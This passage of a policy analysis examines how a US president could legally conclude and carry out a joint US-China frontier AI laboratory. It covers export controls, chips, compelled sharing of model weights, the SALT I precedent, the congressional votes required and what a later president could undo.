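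Congress would have a slightly better chance if the department formally repealed the control. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can overturn a new agency rule by a joint resolution, which has a faster procedure in the Senate. The president can veto the resolution. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release announcing the planned repeal already counted as a rule under the act (Pillsbury, another law firm). A licence for one company would not count as a rule, because the act excludes decisions about particular parties. A president who wanted to avoid a vote would therefore leave the control in place and issue licences to individual companies.

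Sharing staff may require export licences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export, usually to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". If an American engineer in California explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague, he may need a licence even though nothing has crossed a border. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, published information or basic research that researchers are free to publish. The laboratory could not rely on the research exception because it would keep much of its work secret.

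A deemed export needs a licence only if exporting the technology would, and the control lists were written mainly for hardware, software and manufacturing methods. They leave out much of what a frontier AI researcher knows, such as how to mix training data or why a large training run failed. The Commerce Department could add more of this knowledge to the lists, and Congress could order it to. Under present rules, a president who favoured the laboratory could let most of the research staff share what they know.

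Military models would face stricter rules. If a company designed a model specially for weapons, the State Department might classify it as a defence article. The sanctions law passed after the Tiananmen killings suspends arms export licences for China. The president can end that suspension by reporting to Congress, without a vote, as Clinton did for nuclear exports.

### Chips and money

The Chinese site would need an export licence for its chips, but the American site would not, because its chips would stay in the country. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law with the annual defence bill, the Commerce Department will have to refuse licences for newer chips. The published text has no exception for an international agreement, so the president would then need another law to equip the Chinese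 site with the best hardware.

He could avoid this by putting all the advanced chips at the American site and letting Chinese researchers use them there. That would be awkward for China, which would depend on a data centre that the United States could shut. Remote access from China might run into the administration's new limits on such access, but the administration wrote those limits and could change them.

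Congress would have to appropriate any public money for the laboratory every year, and either house could refuse the money or restrict it with a rider. The Wolf Amendment would already keep NASA and the White House science office from planning the laboratory with China. The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and takes part in ITER, would be the natural host.

Private money would weaken this veto point. If AI companies paid for the American site themselves, opponents could not stop it by leaving its funding out of a spending bill. They would have to pass a law against it, with enough votes to overcome a filibuster and a veto.

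### Models that belong to companies

The government does not own the best American models, so it cannot promise to share them without their owners' help. The simplest way to get that help would be to pay the companies. A company might also agree because it wanted government contracts, better relations with its regulators, or access to the Chinese companies' work.

If a company refused, the president would have few clear powers to compel it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets him make companies accept and prioritise contracts that the national defence requires. Its definition of national defence includes some assistance to foreign countries, so his lawyers could argue that the act applies. But presidents have used it mostly to get goods and services for American needs, and a court might well doubt that Congress meant it to force a company to give its most valuable secrets to a rival.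 Congress also has to renew most of the act periodically and could limit it then.

The emergency powers behind most sanctions are also a poor fit for an agreement to pool frontier AI. They let a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but do not clearly let him order an American company to enter into one.

The Supreme Court has been wary of presidents who take private property without authorization from Congress. In 1952 it ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In 1984, in a case about pesticide data, it held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to compensate a company for disclosing them. Compensation for the weights of a leading model could be enormous.

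Congress could settle all this by passing a law. It did something more drastic for nuclear energy in 1946, when it gave the government ownership of all fissile material and tight control of the related information. A law on AI could require companies to license their models to the laboratory. It could also set the price and protect the companies from lawsuits.

### Limits on other AI projects and the SALT I precedent

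The fifth part of the agreement, which limits AI projects outside the laboratory, is the hardest for a president to deliver alone. No federal law requires a company to get permission to train a large model. The president could order the armed forces to stop training their own large models, but a binding promise to China to do so would fall under a 1961 arms control law.

Under that law, 22 U.S.C. 2573(b) (*Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*), no action under "this chapter or any other Act" may commit the United States to cutting or capping its forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner" unless the president makes an Article II treaty or Congress passes a further law. The original version covered any obligation to disarm or to reduce or limit forces. Congress added the phrase "in a militarily significant manner" in 1994.

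It is unclear how much of the laboratory agreement the law would cover. A commercial chatbot is not an armament in the ordinary sense, so the law might not cover limits on private companies, even those that sell to the armed forces. It would probably cover a promise to stop the Defense Department from training large models for targeting or cyberattack. Since the agreement covers both military and private projects, cautious government lawyers would want a treaty or a statute.

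A president who wanted neither of these routes could try two others. He could claim to act on his own constitutional authority and not under any act of Congress, or he could make the limit a political commitment, which does not "obligate" the United States. Jimmy Carter's administration did much the same as the second in 1977, when an arms agreement with the Soviet Union expired. The two governments announced separately that they would keep observing it during further talks, and the administration treated its announcement as a statement of policy.

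The expiring agreement was the SALT I interim agreement of 1972, which is also the best precedent for approving military limits by ordinary law. It capped the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. Richard Nixon signed it on 26 May 1972 together with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He sent the treaty to the Senate alone and the interim agreement to both houses for approval by joint resolution. The State Department explained that the interim agreement was "limited in scope and time" and would apply only until the two countries negotiated a fuller treaty.

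The House approved the interim agreement by 330 to 7 on 18 August (Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*). The Senate added an amendment by Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, to ask that any later treaty not leave the United States with fewer long-range weapons than the Soviet Union. The House accepted the changes by 308 to 4 (Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*). Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September (Congress's *Public Law 92-448*, 1972), and the agreement took effect three days later.

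The political setting was similar to the one that Trump will face, with a Republican president and Democratic majorities in both houses. But Congress had to accept much less in the interim agreement than it would in a joint laboratory. The agreement gave the Soviet Union no technology or money, and it let the United States keep its existing missiles. The lopsided votes show that Congress will use this route for an agreement it likes, but they are weak evidence of how it would treat one that gave a rival the country's best models.

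The Justice Department later defended the route in *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996), a legal opinion for the White House. It concluded that Congress can pass a statute authorising the president to make an agreement that changes an arms control treaty, without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. It based this on Congress's powers over war and defence and on precedents including SALT I and the 1975 agreements with Egypt and Israel, under which Americans helped run an early-warning system in the Sinai.

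Not all lawyers accept that a statute can take the place of a treaty. The opinion cites Armen Vartian, who considered Congress's power over arms control "nearly unlimited", but also Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar who argued that the treaty process is not optional. It quotes a State Department lawyer who wrote in 1988 that all but one of the significant arms control agreements of recent decades had gone to the Senate as treaties. Since then, the Senate has said more than once, when approving arms treaties, that it expects militarily significant limits to be submitted as treaties. A president could probably use a statute lawfully, but senators would likely object to the form of the agreement as well as its content.

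### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses by wide margins in November 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Vice President JD Vance would break a tie for the Republicans, so a Democratic majority in the Senate means at least 51 seats, counting independents who vote with the party. If Democrats hold exactly 51, they need 9 Republicans to reach 60 votes and 16 to reach 67. Each additional seat reduces both numbers by one.

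The president would therefore need more than his own party's support to get the laboratory approved. Democratic leaders will decide which treaties and bills come to the floor, and they have attacked Trump for giving China too much. Warren is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. She said in September that Congress should set AI export policy by legislation, not leave it to talks between the administration and China (Roll Call). Republicans are hardly more favourable, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act almost unanimously. Many members of both parties would have to change their minds, perhaps after a serious AI accident or a change in relations with China.

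Some members of Congress want to stop the work the laboratory would do. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). If the bill became law, the American site probably could not develop the most capable systems unless Congress made an exception. The Chinese site could continue under Chinese law, but Americans working there might face prosecution, depending on the ban's scope.

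The act would also meet part of the agreement's requirements by stopping rival projects in the United States. It fits better with an agreement that neither country will build such systems than with one to build them together. Casar has described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress. This ban would still let the laboratory do some work, but it would rule out a method that frontier companies increasingly use.

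Either ban would need the votes of 218 representatives and 60 senators plus Trump's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override his veto. Trump is unlikely to sign. He said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation meant to suppress the technology and "won't allow that".

### Four routes for the whole agreement

The table counts votes on the assumption that every member takes part.

| Route | Votes to conclude it | What it would still need | How Congress could stop it |
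|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators | Money, and probably a law to bind companies | 34 senators vote no, or the Senate never votes |
| Congressional-executive agreement | 218 representatives and 60 senators | Money each year | 218 representatives or 41 senators refuse |
| Sole executive agreement | None | Money, and laws for compulsory sharing, private limits and any chips that Congress has banned | Refuse the money, or pass a ban with 218 and 60, then 290 and 67 after a veto |
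| Political commitment carried out through licences | None | The same as a sole executive agreement | The same as a sole executive agreement |

A treaty would give the military limits the firmest legal footing, but it would need the most senators. The Justice Department notes that a treaty can override an earlier conflicting statute if the treaty is "self-executing", meaning that courts can apply it directly. In theory, 67 senators could therefore set aside a chip ban without the House. But the Senate often declares that a treaty is not self-executing, and the House would still have to approve any funding. A treaty also could not by itself make it a crime for a company to train a large model. The president would then need majorities in both houses in addition to two thirds of the Senate.

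A congressional-executive agreement looks like the most practical route for the whole package. One law could approve the agreement, lift the ban on chips for the laboratory, require companies to share their models, limit other projects and satisfy the 1961 arms control law. In the *Validity* opinion, the Justice Department quoted a Supreme Court justice's view that when a president acts with authority from Congress, "his authority is at its maximum". This route needs seven fewer senators than a treaty, but it also needs the House's approval, and 41 senators could still filibuster the bill. Congress could prevent a filibuster with an expedited procedure, though it would need to pass that procedure first.

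The same law would give Congress many chances to add conditions. Congress could allow safety research but not the transfer of model weights, or require the president to certify that the Chinese site had no links to the army. It could also split the agreement into stages and vote on each.

A sole executive agreement would bind the United States internationally without any vote, but the president would have trouble carrying it out and might well be unable to keep his obligation to China. His own powers cover negotiations with China and orders to the armed forces, but do not clearly extend to private property, exports or domestic research. His legal position is weakest where Congress has legislated against an action. The 1996 opinion did not decide how far he could change the country's treaty obligations alone, and it expressed doubt that a power to end treaties would include a power to add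 to them.

A political commitment avoids that problem by promising less. Trump and Xi could announce a joint laboratory the way they announced the incident channel, and the Commerce Department could license the parts that the law allows. Willing companies could contribute model weights, Chinese researchers could work at the American site, and older chips could go to China. None of this would need a treaty or congressional approval, so opponents could stop the project only by passing a law over a veto or by putting a ban in a bill too important for the president to veto. They would probably try the annual defence bill, as they did with chips.

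The resulting laboratory would be much smaller than the one in the example, with no compulsory contributions, no binding limits on other projects and probably little public money. It could still give China the weights of a leading model, the most consequential part of the agreement, if one company were willing.

Congress could close this gap in advance by requiring an approving law before anyone transfers frontier weights to a rival, or by requiring that any pooling agreement be a treaty. In 1996 it considered a provision to bar substantive changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty unless the president made them by treaty. That proposal led the White House to ask for the Justice Department's opinion. A similar rule for AI would need to get past a veto.

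### What proposals for joint AI projects recommend

Writers who propose joint AI projects have focused mostly on how to run them, and less on how a government would approve them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) considers an international partnership to develop and distribute frontier AI, and a joint safety project modelled partly on ITER. The two proposals differ considerably under American law. A safety project could start small, within existing programmes and budgets, whereas a partnership that distributed frontier models would immediately raise the question of exports to China.

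*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international institution with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, and a moratorium everywhere else. The moratorium would make the plan hard to carry out through licences. A president could invite companies to join the consortium, but would need Congress to forbid the rest of the industry from competing with it.

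Intelsat, the international satellite consortium examined in MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), is a more gradual model. It began under interim agreements in 1964 and moved to permanent ones in the early 1970s. An interim AI agreement might let the partners learn whether they could work together before they settled the hardest terms. Congress has approved an interim arrangement with a rival by ordinary law before, in SALT I. The analogy is weaker on security, because Intelsat's American member sold a communications service, mostly to friendly countries, and the United States could share the use of a satellite without handing over the means to build one.

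### What a later president could undo

Under any of the four routes, a later president could probably end American participation without Congress, unless a statute stopped him. Even if Congress had passed a law to carry out the agreement, he could withdraw staff and stop issuing licences where that law left him the choice.

He could stop some contributions quickly. The government can revoke a licence for chips that have not shipped, and the administration can leave the laboratory out of its next budget. Chips already in China would keep working, perhaps for years, but they would gradually fall behind newer chips and might become harder to maintain without American parts and software.

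A later president could not take back the model's weights. Weights are a computer file, and any government or company with a copy can run it, alter it and copy it again without American permission. The president could order the Chinese site to delete the file but could not reliably check that it had. The researchers would also keep what they had learned. Better models would make the shared one less valuable over time, but would not remove whatever dangerous abilities it had.

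Most of Congress's tools are slow. The State Department reports new agreements once a month, and a resolution of disapproval can take weeks to reach the floor, but a company could transfer a frontier model's weights in hours. If a president announced a political commitment and licensed the transfer on the same day, the transfer could be finished before Congress received the text. In the last weeks of his term, it could also be finished before his successor took office. A review period would protect Congress only if the law forbade the transfer until the review was over.

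The order of delivery would therefore be one of the main disputes in any negotiation. China would have good reason to ask for the weights first, since a new American president could cut off everything else. American negotiators would prefer to begin with staff exchanges and time on shared computers, which they could stop if China broke its promises. Congress could require the order American negotiators prefer by law, much as it set conditions on nuclear exports to China in 1985.

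The laboratory could also let both countries use a model without giving either a copy. The weights would stay on guarded computers, and researchers would send questions and receive answers. Each government could withdraw by switching off its site. However, a determined user can train a weaker imitation on a model's answers. This arrangement would give China less and be easier to defend in Congress, but China would have to trust the next American president to leave the computers on.
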